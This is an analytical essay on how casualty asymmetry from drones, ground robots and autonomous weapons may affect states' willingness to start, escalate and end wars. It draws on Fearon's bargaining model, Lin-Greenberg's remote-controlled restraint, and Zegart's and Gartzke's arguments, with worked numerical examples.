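# Casualty asymmetry and the willingness to fight against machines

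## What casualty asymmetry is and why it might matter

Casualty asymmetry exists when one side's people face much less risk of death or injury in a fight than the other side's. Armies have sought it for as long as they have had weapons that work at a distance. More recently, uncrewed systems have spread. These are aircraft, vehicles and boats with nobody on board, steered by software or by a person far away. They let a force attack people while keeping most of its own people out of reach. Political scientists, soldiers and AI researchers disagree about how this affects how often states fight, how far the fighting escalates and how it ends.

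One example is a position in Ukraine's Kharkiv region that Ukrainian forces attacked both with soldiers and with machines alone. In the summer of 2025 Russian soldiers held a dugout and the tree line around it. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that neighbouring Ukrainian units had already assaulted the position twice and failed. Then the 3rd Separate Assault Brigade tried with machines alone. According to the fullest account, Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, a first-person-view (FPV) drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines struck the dugout's entrance. An FPV drone is a small, cheap drone that its pilot steers using its camera, usually into the target. As a second robot drove up, two surviving Russians held out a cardboard sign saying that they wanted to surrender, and a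 small reconnaissance drone led them to the Ukrainian lines. Ukrainian infantry, who had waited five kilometres away according to *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*, then took the tree line in about 15 minutes. Defense One (2026) quoted the brigade as saying that it had done this "without infantry and without losses on our side".

Soldiers on both sides could die in the first two assaults, but only Russians could die in the third. The account needs some caution because it comes from the brigade itself, though the brigade released video of the surrender, and because the two failed assaults may have worn down the defenders before the robots arrived. According to dev.ua, the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, says it has since carried out more than 50 such operations. RAND's commentary *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) is more cautious. It argues that ground robots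 will matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future and that nobody should read too much into one capture.

### A matter of degree

The definition depends on risk, which comes in degrees. Engineers have long been moving soldiers away from danger. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) points out that during the Second World War the German army fielded the Goliath, a small, remote-controlled tracked vehicle that carried an explosive charge. Gartzke argues more broadly that through all the earlier changes in weapons, harming the enemy still meant risking harm oneself, and that uncrewed systems have begun to break that link. How far they have broken it depends on where the people behind the weapon are and what can reach them there.

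| Weapon | Where the people who use it are | What can still hurt them |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery | Beside the gun, kilometres behind the front | Return fire and enemy drones |
| Crewed bomber | In the aircraft, near or over the target | Air defences and fighters |
| Remotely piloted aircraft, such as the American Reaper | At a ground station, often in another country | Very little, unless the enemy can strike the base |
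| FPV drone | Under cover, kilometres behind the front | Enemy drones and shells aimed at operators |
| Ground robot | Under cover behind the front, with a crew who charge and repair it | The same as for FPV drones |
| Autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one | Wherever they launch it from | Depends on its range |

Newer machines do not always make their operators safer. A Reaper pilot in Nevada is in far less danger than an FPV pilot in a cellar in Donetsk, although the Reaper is the older machine. Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025) describes Rubikon, an elite Russian unit whose mission is to find and kill Ukrainian drone operators. The Kyiv Independent found the same speciality across the state-backed drone system that Moscow has built out of volunteer groups. An enemy that can hunt the operators makes the risks to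 the two sides somewhat more equal again.

Ground robots are now common enough to matter. By Zinkevych's account, relayed by Charter 97 (2026), his company kept a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun alone at a position, where it held off Russian advances. A crew about four kilometres from the line of contact serviced it every two days, which took four hours at first and two once the crew had more batteries. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports that Ukrainian ground robots ran more than 25,000 missions across the front in August 2026, including supply runs and the evacuation of wounded as well as combat. Any estimate of soldiers' exposure should include the robots that carry ammunition, because they take drivers off roads that drones watch.

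A Reaper crew is already about as safe as a crew can be, so handing its decisions to software would hardly make it safer. But remote control limits how many machines a force can send, because each one ties up an operator and depends on a radio link that the enemy can jam. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that autonomous weapons could escape both limits, which would let a few safe people send a great many machines. Partly autonomous weapons already exist. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) counts at least 24 models of loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and then crashes into a target, across 16 countries. One of them, the Israeli Harpy, can find and destroy radars whose positions were unknown before launch. The paper adds that governments and manufacturers are often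 vague about whether anyone has used these weapons in combat without human oversight.

Casualty ratios are a poor measure of all this, although people often quote them. In March 2026 Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, said that his units were wiping out 400 Russians for every Ukrainian they lost, at $878 in matériel for each Russian (Mazurenko, 2026, *Wiping out one Russian soldier costs US$878, Ukrainian drone commander says*). This is a commander's claim about his own force, and even if it is exactly right, it describes a branch with about 2% of the army's headcount that inflicts more than a third of Russian losses, according to DroneXL (2026). The infantry in the trenches ahead of the drone crews do not have such a favorable ratio. A country can therefore have an extreme asymmetry in one part of its army and still lose large numbers of soldiers from the rest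 of it.

### Whose willingness to fight

"Willingness to fight" can refer to the willingness of leaders, the public or soldiers. Leaders decide whether to start, widen or end a war. The public supplies the money and recruits, and in many countries can remove its leaders. Soldiers decide whether to hold a position or leave it. Machines may affect each group differently, and most disputes about machines and war come from treating evidence about one group as evidence about another.

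The surrender of the two Russians with the cardboard sign is evidence about soldiers' willingness to fight, but almost none about the Kremlin's. Its army was still fighting sixteen months later, when Russian drones stopped a Ukrainian assault by 28 armed robots and no soldiers (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons reduce the attacker's casualties in offensive war and, as a result, political opposition to it. This assumes that the public will object less to a war if fewer of its own soldiers die, and that public opposition was holding the leader back. Either assumption could be wrong. Voters may object to the expense or to the killing of foreigners, and some rulers have little to fear from voters.

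*Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 essay on uncrewed war, argues that killing people will remain the objective even when machines do the fighting, because human suffering has the greatest effect on political will. This argument concerns the people under attack, a different population from the one in the previous argument, so both could be true. Even within one country, groups can respond in opposite ways. Bombardment may persuade a platoon to give up while persuading its home town that the war is worth fighting.

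### The bargaining model of war

Explaining how a change in casualties affects leaders' decisions requires some account of why leaders fight at all. Political scientists usually start with the model in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Fearon observes that wars destroy lives and property, and that most end in a settlement both sides would have been better off signing on the first day. Explaining a war therefore requires showing why the two sides failed to find a deal they both preferred to fighting, not just that a state had something to gain by winning.

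Fearon's illustration uses money. Two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it, or they can fight. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of taking the whole sum, so it is worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31 leaves both better off than a fight would.

The general version works the same way. Let the prize be worth 1 and call the sides A and B. A deal gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. For simplicity, assume that neither side likes or dislikes gambling for its own sake. The value of war to each is then:

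- for A: p − c_A
- for B: 1 − p − c_B

A prefers any deal in which x is above p − c_A to war. B prefers any deal that leaves it more than 1 − p − c_B, so x must be below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any deal between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is c_A + c_B.

Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side's losses from fighting would be worth 0.2. War is then worth 0.4 to A and 0.2 to B, a total of 0.6, so fighting wastes 0.4 of the prize. The bargaining range for A's share runs from 0.4 to 0.8. If they settle at 0.6, each side gets 0.2 more than it could expect from fighting.

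A side's cost in this model is everything it loses by fighting, including lives and money, measured against how much it wants the prize. A country that cares little about a dispute therefore has a high cost even if it expects few deaths. Casualty asymmetry lowers one side's cost, because machines reduce the number of lives it loses. This narrows the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting from that side's end, and lowering both sides' costs narrows it from both ends, but some range remains as long as fighting has a cost for either side. The argument that machines will lead to more war by lowering its cost is therefore incomplete unless it explains why the two sides would miss the deals that remain.

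Fearon finds two good reasons. (He allows a third, that some prizes cannot be split, but thinks that states can usually get around this with payments or by linking the dispute to other issues.)

The first is private information. Each side knows things the other does not about its own strength and resolve, meaning how much cost it will bear to get what it wants. Suppose the numbers above still hold, but A is unsure how much B wants the prize. B's cost of war, relative to the stakes, may be 0.2, in which case B will accept any demand up to 0.80. If B wants the prize badly, its cost may be only 0.05, and it will fight over any demand above 0.65. A can demand 0.65 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.80, which yields 0.80 if B is the less determined kind and a war worth 0.4 to A if B is not. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is the less determined kind, demanding 0.80 is worth 0.68 on average.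 That is more than 0.65, so a rational A makes the larger demand and accepts a 30% chance of a war that neither side wants.

B cannot fix this by telling A that it is determined. A knows that a less determined B would say the same, because being believed would raise its share from 0.20 to 0.35. Fearon's example is July 1914. The German state secretary Gottlieb von Jagow wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and when Russia did warn that it would fight, the warnings had little effect on what German leaders believed. States therefore look for signals that a bluffer would be unwilling to send, such as mobilising troops or stationing them abroad. Gartzke sees a problem with using machines for this, because a government that risks only hardware reveals little about how much it would be willing to suffer.

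The second reason is that no court can hold a state to its promises. Suppose that the prize yields its value every year, that A is about to become stronger, and that each side values next year's share at 90% of this year's. B can see that A will demand more once it has the strength to do so, and nothing A promises today will bind it then. Write p₁ for A's present chance of winning, p₂ for its chance from next year on, and δ for the 90%. Fearon shows that B does better to fight now whenever

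δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

With p₁ at 0.6 and B's cost at 0.2, this happens once p₂ exceeds roughly 0.67, even if A offers B the entire prize this year. Powell (2006) traced several other kinds of bargaining failure to the same cause, large and rapid shifts in the distribution of power. A state about to field a machine army that its neighbour cannot match might produce such a shift.

The model treats each state as a single person who both chooses war and suffers its losses. Fearon deliberately sets aside the explanation that leaders enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he believes it is very important in practice. This simplification matters a good deal for casualty asymmetry, because the deaths and injuries that machines prevent would fall first on soldiers and their families and affect leaders only through politics. Whether c_A drops when a government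 replaces soldiers with robots depends on how much the danger to soldiers affected its leaders before.

### Four views

The literature contains four views of what happens next, and a writer can hold more than one. Gartzke, for instance, expects both more frequent wars and more attacks on civilians.

- **Force is used more often**, because leaders who send machines have fewer deaths to answer for at home.
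- **Crises stay smaller**, because a government that loses a machine has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew.
- **The exposed side gives in**, because its people keep dying and it has no way to make the attacker's people pay.
- **The exposed side holds out and the war spreads**, because people who cannot reach the enemy's soldiers look for something they can reach, such as its civilians.

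## Two views of crises: force used more often, or fights kept smaller

In a crisis, two governments are in open dispute and either might send forces against the other, but they are not yet at war. Some writers expect leaders to send forces more often in a crisis when nobody on their own side can die. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg agrees in *The Remote Revolution* (2025), but argues that clashes involving machines are less likely to grow into wars.

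### Dead soldiers as a brake on leaders

The worry that leaders will go to war more readily when their own citizens lose little by it goes back to Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace. Citizens lose lives and money in a war, so leaders who answer to them should be wary of starting one. Kaag and Kreps (2014) argue in *Drone Warfare* that armed drones expose "a loophole in Kant's democratic peace theory". They write about the American campaign of drone strikes on suspected terrorists, much of it in countries where the United States was not officially at war. In Pakistan alone, the strikes had killed more than two thousand people by early 2014, according to Ord (2014) in *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*.

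Technology and Society's review of the book, *Drone Warfare (War and Conflict in the Modern World)*, explains how the usual checks on drone strikes fail. Few soldiers come home dead, so voters have little reason to notice the strikes. Members of Congress who vote to restrain strikes will be blamed if terrorists then attack, and will get no credit if they don't. Judges usually defer to the government on national security, and a judge who had to approve a strike beforehand might have only minutes to decide. Kaag and Kreps consider a special court to approve strikes, like the one that authorises American intelligence surveillance, but the surveillance court approves nearly everything the government asks for. So very little stops a president who wants to strike. Kaag and Kreps call this a moral hazard, the economists' term for taking more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Foreign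 Policy In Focus' *As Drones Grown More Precise Their Targets Become Increasingly Vague* quotes a 2012 newspaper piece in which they add that accurate weapons may make policymakers careless about whom they choose to kill.

American strikes outside combat zones increased markedly under President Obama, as this argument predicts. But Technology and Society points out that much of the critique applies to American counter-terrorism policy in general. Legislators would fear blame just as much if the president used cruise missiles launched from a ship. Nobody knows how many of the strikes would have gone ahead with crewed aircraft. The campaign is also weak evidence about crises between states, because the people under attack had no air force to respond with.

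In *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (Cato Unbound, 2012), the peace studies scholar David Cortright says he has no objection to drones keeping soldiers safer. He is concerned that they weaken the moral and political constraints on using force at all. Just war doctrine, which addresses when a war is morally permissible, starts from a presumption against force, and Cortright thinks that, applied honestly, it would rule out most of the wars that leaders call just. If he is right, fear of casualties may have been preventing some wars that moral argument should have prevented but didn't.

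### The same argument for autonomous weapons

Simmons-Edler and colleagues extend the argument to autonomous weapons. Their version requires only that armies use machines to replace soldiers in direct combat, and several large militaries had already said they were moving in that direction when the paper was written in 2024. It does not depend on superhuman AI or on the weapons working badly. They assume that autonomous weapons comply with basic military ethics and kill no more civilians than conventional war does, though they think this is optimistic.

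Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect major powers to invade much weaker countries more often, because fewer deaths among their own soldiers mean less opposition at home. The additional wars could outweigh the lives saved in each one. Against a rival of similar strength, a government that risks only machines will find it easier to start "low intensity" conflicts, any of which could widen. The paper argues that the problem gets worse as the weapons improve, because better weapons replace more soldiers, so making the software more accurate would not solve it.

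Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expect the public to see less of what happens, because there would be fewer soldiers on the battlefield to witness it and fewer journalists reporting from where they fight. An army can then hide war crimes more easily, and fewer officials need to know about a campaign. Leaders may also fail to learn that a weapon performs badly, and so overestimate what it can do. The researchers doubt that a human "in the loop" helps much, because in practice this increasingly means someone who presses a button with little idea of what the machine has selected or why.

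Their main remedy is to ban formations made up entirely of machines and to require a meaningful number of people on the battlefield alongside them. Uncomfortably, this policy would keep some soldiers in danger partly to make their leaders hesitate. Ord notes that the same reasoning applies to ambulances and blood transfusions, which also reduce deaths on the side that has them and so have probably led to more wars. Ord does not mean this to ridicule the argument. Conscription has the opposite effect, making war politically harder because it puts the children of voters and politicians at risk. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, proposes a way to restore restraint without endangering soldiers. Congress would have to renew the authority to use semi-autonomous lethal weapons every two years, and a named person would have to answer for each lethal action.

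In their position paper, Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not estimate how many more wars to expect. They also concede that if an aggressive state built autonomous weapons that its opponents could not counter with conventional forces, human-controlled machines or nuclear deterrence, those opponents might need autonomous weapons of their own.

Ord thinks the general argument is still significant but has gaps. Some wars may be good to join, and he gives intervention against the Rwandan genocide as a possible example. The effect may also be temporary, since each new weapon makes war easier to wage for whoever has it first, and rivals then get it too. And if machines save lives in each war, total deaths could fall even as wars become more common.

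This last point depends on whose deaths one counts. Suppose a country fights ten wars, each of which kills 1,000 of its own people and 10,000 of the other side's. If machines cut its own deaths to 100 per war and it fights fifteen wars, its total falls from 10,000 to 1,500, while the other side's rises from 100,000 to 150,000. For the combined total to fall, the machines would also have to reduce the other side's deaths per war. Ord thinks this is possible where drones replace bombers, because a drone can fly closer and get a better view of its target. It is less clear where they replace troops or police.

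### What cheaper war does in the bargaining model

In the example from the bargaining model, A would win with probability 0.6, fighting cost each side 0.2, and any deal that gave A between 0.40 and 0.80 suited both. Suppose A replaces most of its soldiers with machines and its cost falls to 0.02. The value of war to A rises from 0.4 to 0.58. If A holds half the prize today, it used to prefer keeping that half to fighting. Now it would rather fight, although its chance of winning is the same.

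The size of this effect depends on how much of A's cost came from deaths rather than money or other losses. If deaths made up only half of A's original cost and the machines prevented all of them, its cost would fall to 0.1. War would then be worth 0.50 to A, no better than what it already has.

Even the larger fall does not lead to war. B still loses 0.2 by fighting, so it prefers any deal that gives A up to 0.80 to a war. Any deal that gives A between 0.58 and 0.80 suits both sides. A can threaten, and B can avoid a war by handing over a little more than 0.08 of the prize. On these assumptions, the machines get A a better settlement. This is bad for B, but it is not the increase in fighting that Kaag and Kreps warn about.

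Lower losses from fighting do make war more likely when A is unsure how much B will concede. Suppose, as before, that B will concede either at most 0.80 or at most 0.65, and that A thinks the two equally likely.

- At its old cost, A can expect 0.60 from demanding 0.80: half of 0.80 plus half of the 0.40 that war is worth. It can have 0.65 for certain, so it demands 0.65 and there is no war.
- With machines, the same gamble is worth half of 0.80 plus half of 0.58, or 0.69. A demands 0.80, and there is a 50% chance of war.

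At the old cost, A would take the gamble only if it was more than 62.5% sure that B would back down. At the new cost, about 32% is enough. I think the argument about political brakes usually leaves this step out. Leaders who don't fear casualties will leave less margin for error in what they demand than leaders who do, so they will press harder and misjudge their opponents more often.

Overconfidence also matters more when A's cost of fighting falls. Suppose A's leaders have heard only good reports about their machines and put their chance of winning at 0.9, while B correctly puts A's chance at 0.6. B will concede up to 0.80. At the old cost, A would settle for anything above 0.70, so a deal is possible. At the new cost, A wants at least 0.88, so no deal exists. In Fearon's $100 example, two people who are each sure of winning both hold out for at least $80. He adds that two fully rational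 governments could disagree like this only if one knew something that the other did not. The loss of scrutiny that Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe could produce this kind of ignorance inside a government as well as between governments.

In Fearon's other route to war, B attacks now because it expects A to be stronger next year. The cost of war hardly affects this decision. With the earlier numbers, B attacks once A's future chance of winning passes 0.669 if war costs B 0.2, and 0.667 if it costs B 0.02. So if machines make this kind of war more likely, they will do so mainly by changing who would win, rather than by reducing casualties.

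### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg's theory starts from what happens after the first clash. Strategists, following the nuclear theorist Herman Kahn, picture escalation as a ladder that governments climb by responding to each other. Whether a crisis grows therefore depends heavily on how a government reacts to a loss. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) calls this milder response to losing a drone remote-controlled restraint and gives several reasons for it.

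A government that loses a drone has less need to retaliate than one that loses a crewed aircraft. Governments strike back partly to prevent the next attack, and they usually try to keep the response in proportion to the harm. A Predator drone cost the US Air Force just over $4 million, against $17 million for a comparable crewed reconnaissance plane, and no crew dies when one is shot down. That loss may be too small for leaders to feel they must respond. Their reputation also suffers less if they don't, because the public is not demanding revenge.

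Lost machines also provoke less anger, because most of the anger comes from people being killed or captured. Lin-Greenberg draws on psychological research which finds that angry people want to punish whoever wronged them and will take bigger risks to do it. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States responded with a massive military mobilisation.

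Finally, a government can keep quiet about a drone. *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), the doctoral thesis behind the book, gives the example of the Pentagon, which took months to admit that Syrian forces had shot down one of its drones in 2015. Silence is much harder when the other side is holding a pilot. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down and imprisoned the American pilot Gary Powers, and a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg told MIT News (*How drones are altering contemporary warfare*) that with a drone the summit would very likely have gone ahead, because the Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to admit that an aircraft had entered its airspace and the United States would have ignored the matter. This is a reasonable guess about a single case.

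The book extends the theory to the state that the drones fly against. Lin-Greenberg argues that a drone is less of an affront to that state's honour than a crewed aircraft, so its leaders feel less pressure to respond aggressively. He also argues that drones widen what he calls the "menu of options". A leader who would once have had to choose between a protest and an air raid can now send a surveillance drone or make a limited strike, both well short of war. According to Schleusener, the book's examples include Israel's use of drones across its borders, which let it send warnings without risking a crew.

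Drones may also prevent war by collecting intelligence. This fits the bargaining model fairly well, since private information is one of the model's explanations for war. A drone that watches a border can show how many troops are there, which should bring two governments' estimates of who would win closer together. It is less useful for judging how much a government cares about the dispute. In the example above, A was unsure about B's resolve. A camera cannot show resolve directly, but it may show B moving troops at some expense, which is evidence of resolve.

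Lin-Greenberg concludes in his thesis that the spread of drones will increase the number of military confrontations, and he describes the overall result as "more but milder conflicts". Like Kaag and Kreps, he uses the term "moral hazard" in his book for what happens when leaders see little downside to using force. Events in Europe in 2025 illustrate both the frequency and the mildness. MIT News reports that Russia frequently flew drones into NATO territory and that NATO countries typically tried to shoot them down. When three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO aircraft intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

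Lin-Greenberg states several limits to his theory. A state with few drones may not be able to tolerate repeated losses. Rivals who expect no retaliation will shoot at drones more readily, as he found in one of his wargames. I think the theory is also strongest when the drone is unarmed, because most of its mechanisms concern the side that lost the machine. If a drone kills forty soldiers in a barracks, it is not obvious why the absence of a pilot would do much to calm their government, though the book's claim about honour implies that it would help somewhat.

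### The number of incidents and the chance that one grows

Both sides expect more incidents. They disagree about whether the chance of each one growing into a war falls enough to offset the increase. The figures in this table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| | Incidents | Chance that each becomes a war | Expected number of wars | Chance of at least one war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
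| Crewed aircraft | 10 | 5% | 0.5 | 40% |
| Drones, if restraint is strong | 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 33% |
| Drones, if restraint is weaker | 40 | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |

The expected number of wars is the number of incidents multiplied by the chance that each one leads to war. The last column also assumes that incidents are independent, which is doubtful because one shootdown may make the next more dangerous. In both drone rows, each incident is much less likely to lead to war than one with a crewed aircraft, but the overall risk of war falls in one row and rises in the other. If drones quadruple the number of incidents, the chance per incident has to fall to less than a quarter of its original value, here below 1.25%, to reduce the risk of war. If drones only double the number, the chance has to fall below 2.5%.

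The effect of drones on the risk of war also depends on how many of their missions are new. Lin-Greenberg points out that a drone sometimes replaces a crewed aircraft and sometimes flies a mission that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose that 10 of the 40 drone incidents come from missions that crews would have flown anyway, and the other 30 come from new ones. If each drone incident has a 1% chance of leading to war, the replacements lower the expected number of wars by 0.4 and the new missions raise it by 0.3. At 2%, the replacements lower it by 0.3 and the new missions raise it by 0.6. A rule limiting drones to missions that crews would otherwise have flown would keep the reduction without the added risk, but it is hard to see how anyone could enforce it.

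If drone incidents seldom lead to war, the drones may not be the reason. Leaders may be sending drones into disputes over which they would never have risked a pilot. Those disputes are probably minor, and minor disputes seldom become wars whatever the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg replies to a version of this objection that governments do not reserve drones for trivial missions, since China flies them over disputed waters in the East and South China Seas and the United States has sent them to the Baltics. He also notes that a government cannot guarantee a quiet crisis, because its rival's actions also shape the crisis. These are fair points, but they show only that some drone missions are serious, and the average could still be much less serious than for crewed flights. This makes no difference to a count of past wars, but it could matter a lot for forecasts, because the chance of war per incident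 would rise as governments began to trust drones with more important targets.

The two views also disagree about what to count. For Lin-Greenberg, a crisis is under control if it stays at low levels of escalation, even if the two sides go on skirmishing. By that standard the American strikes in Pakistan succeeded, since they did not lead to a war between the two countries. For Kaag and Kreps, the strikes themselves were the harm. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a large war between states should pay most attention to the expected number of wars, but people who live under the drones' flight path have good reason to care about the number of incidents.

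There is better evidence on how dangerous each incident is than on how much more often drones lead governments to use force. Lin-Greenberg used wargames and a survey to ask officers how they would respond to the loss of a drone or of a crew, and their answers bear directly on the danger of each incident. His thesis also reports experiments on whether people would approve a mission with drones that they would refuse with pilots. But approval in a survey doesn't show how many additional missions governments fly. Measuring that would require knowing how often a government sent a drone when it would otherwise have sent nothing, and governments do not publish that information.

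## Two views of how such wars end: the exposed side gives in, or it holds out

Some disputes become wars even if governments react calmly to the first loss of a machine. Each side then has a reason to expect the other to stop first. The exposed side keeps losing people, while the attacker is often fighting far from home over something it could do without.

Both views describe coercion, which Gartzke distinguishes from conquest using the example of a mugging. A mugger who demands a wallet is coercing the victim, even if the mugger also hurts them, because the victim still decides whether to hand it over. Conquest is like knocking the victim out and taking the wallet, which requires no decision from the victim. Machines that strike from far away can kill people and destroy things, but they cannot yet govern a town, so a war that one side fights mainly with machines usually ends when the people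 under attack decide to end it.

### The case for giving in

A weak side fighting a strong one can hope to win battles or, failing that, to kill enough soldiers that the strong side's public wants the rest brought home. The second is unlikely to work when the strong side fights with machines. Roll Call's *The Drone Debate* (2015) quotes the Stanford political scientist Amy Zegart, who writes that America's enemies used to be sure public pressure to withdraw would build, but that the drones of future combat "won't have families or come back in coffins". People who accept this have little reason to keep fighting, since more of their own would die and the enemy would be no closer to leaving. They may also get better terms now than later, because each month of fighting leaves them with less to bargain with.

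This seems to conflict with the idea that a believable signal is one a bluffer would be unwilling to send. *Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) attributes that idea to Thomas Schelling and other Cold War strategists. The United States kept thousands of troops in Germany as a "tripwire". They could not have won a ground war against the Soviet Union, but their deaths would have drawn America into the war. Schelling asked what a small garrison in West Berlin could do against the Red Army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die" (quoted in *The Truth About Tripwires*, 2021), which a drone cannot do.

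Zegart replies that making a sacrifice at the outset shows that a government is willing to start a war, but gives little evidence of whether it will still be fighting years later. Its enemies should judge that by how much it loses in lives, money and political support as the war goes on. Drones keep all three losses low. No pilot is at risk over the target. A Reaper cost about $12 million and a crewed F-22 fighter about ten times as much. Keeping one American soldier in Afghanistan cost an estimated $2.1 million a year, so the price of a Reaper, excluding its crew and maintenance, would have kept about six soldiers there for a year. A threat to send drones "all day long" is believable because the public would let the government carry it out.

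Stanford News' *Armed drones changing conflict faster than anticipated, Stanford scholar finds* describes later work in which Zegart adds that precise weapons make punishment more certain. She draws on criminology, where researchers have found that the likelihood of punishment often deters people more than its severity does. Traffic light cameras, for instance, reduced violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines did, even when the cameras came with lower fines. By the same logic, a commander may fear a drone that he expects to find him this week more than a huge air campaign that will probably never come.

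Between 2015 and 2017, Zegart tested these ideas by surveying 259 experienced foreign military officers taking classes at the National Defense University and the Naval War College in the United States. The officers rated the importance of different considerations from 1 to 7. Zegart concluded that costly signals are less credible than theorists had assumed and that drones offer new ways to show resolve. Four in five officers also expected that no more than 50 states would have armed drones within a decade, leaving many without them.

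Officers like these know more about military threats than the students and members of the public whom researchers usually survey. But nobody was threatening them when they answered, and Zegart accepts that a survey cannot reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. She was writing about drones that were mostly still in development, essentially uncrewed fighter jets able to survive against air defences, and she limits the claim to states with armed drones facing states that have none. She also sat on the board of Kratos, which builds combat drones, when the study came out. The survey is useful evidence about what officers find credible, but it cannot show that a government under attack would give in.

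### How long each side can last

How long a side holds out depends on both its losses and how much it wants to win. Political scientists have treated willingness to suffer as a part of power since at least Rosen's *War power and the willingness to suffer* (1972). To see how machines could affect a side's endurance, let v be what its aim is worth to it and k its losses each month, in the same units. If it fights until its total losses equal the value of its aim, it lasts v/k months.

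Suppose that A, a strong country fighting abroad, will accept losses of 100 to achieve its aim and loses 10 a month, so it can fight for 10 months. B is fighting at home. It loses 20 a month but will accept losses of 300, so it can fight for 15 months and A leaves first. If A replaces most of its soldiers with machines and its losses fall to 4 a month, it can fight for 25 months. B then gives in first, even though it is as determined as before and its monthly losses haven't risen.

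A war with low losses attracts countries that don't care very much about it. If A joined only because its losses would be low, its aim may be worth only 40. A then lasts 10 months even with machines, and B outlasts it again.

Suppose governments expect B to give in within five months, and go to war if their aim is worth more than five months of fighting. The aim then has to be worth more than 50 with soldiers, but only more than 20 with machines. Machines therefore add wars in which A's aim is worth between 20 and 50. A lasts between 5 and 12.5 months in these wars and B lasts 15, so B wins all of them if it holds out. But machines help countries with more at stake, because the aim A needs to outlast B falls from more than 150 to more than 60.

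B has to guess how committed A is. Suppose A's aim is worth either 100 to A, in which case A is committed, or only 40. With machines, A fights for at least 10 months in either case, so B learns nothing about A's commitment until then. By that point B has lost 200. If A then leaves, B keeps something worth 300 and comes out 100 ahead. If A stays, B is down 200 and should give up. Waiting is therefore better than giving in on the first day only if B thinks there is less than a one in three chance that A is committed.

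If A had sent soldiers, the less committed A would have left after four months, and B would have found this out after losses of 80. Sending machines instead makes A more likely to outlast B here, and it increases the losses B must take to find out whether A will.

Real governments don't follow this rule exactly. A clear-thinking government should ignore past losses and consider only what the next month will bring, so it might stop well before v/k or go on well past it. Governments also find it very hard to know what an aim is worth to someone else. American strategy in Vietnam assumed that Communist forces would reach a breaking point if the United States punished them enough. Mueller, in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, finds that their losses, relative to population, were almost unprecedented in modern history, and that they accepted them for a goal far from central to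 their state's survival. If A thinks B's aim is worth 300 when it is worth 600, B will hold out for 30 months, longer than even a committed A with machines.

Briffa (2014), in *What Determines the Duration of War?*, compares wars with fights between animals and points out that in both, it seems illogical for the weaker side to persist if it will eventually lose. One explanation is private information, as in Fearon's model, where neither side knows the other's numbers. Another is that a side may consider only its own losses.

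### The case for holding out

Gartzke imagines a war in which one side relies on robots and the other on human soldiers. By sending machines, a government shows that it is sensitive to casualties. Its enemy also cannot rule out that it would have stayed out of the war if its own soldiers had been at risk. Both are reasons to think that it might withdraw after fairly modest human losses. Gartzke's example is Mogadishu in 1993, where the deaths of 18 Americans persuaded President Clinton to withdraw. Destroying machines can also make a government withdraw if it hardly cares about the war, but usually it will just replace them.

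The exposed side therefore has little to gain by fighting where the machines are, because its fighters risk their lives there and cannot kill anyone. Gartzke expects them to leave the battlefield, hide among the people of cities, and attack the other side's leaders, supply lines, allies and eventually its civilians. In the example above, either half of this strategy would change the outcome. If B halves its losses by avoiding battle, it lasts 30 months and A lasts 25. If B goes on losing 20 a month but hurts A's people enough to add 3 a month to A's costs, A lasts just over 14 months and B lasts 15.

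Wars like this take a long time because the weaker side shows how much it cares mainly through patience. A strong country that cares less would rather have a large battle early. Gartzke thinks that France at Dien Bien Phu and the United States at Khe Sanh, both in Vietnam, accepted a tactical disadvantage to get one. An army of machines is poor bait, since it offers the other side nobody to kill.

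*Ghost in the Machine* similarly argues that human passions will probably make machine wars easier to start and harder to finish. It cites General Matthew Ridgway, who warned in the 1950s against relying on air and naval power to achieve military objectives. He worried that doing things the "cheap and easy way" could leave a situation on the ground that only large numbers of foot soldiers could bring under control.

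Gartzke predicts that the exposed side will attack civilians. He calls this regrettable, but thinks that a side with no soldiers to confront must choose between attacking non-combatants and losing. He also points out that a rule against targeting civilians, though it looks neutral, favours whichever side has the better technology. His reasoning implies that the weaker side will have to concede if it obeys the rule or cannot reach the attacker's people, so only groups able and willing to kill people far away would hold out.

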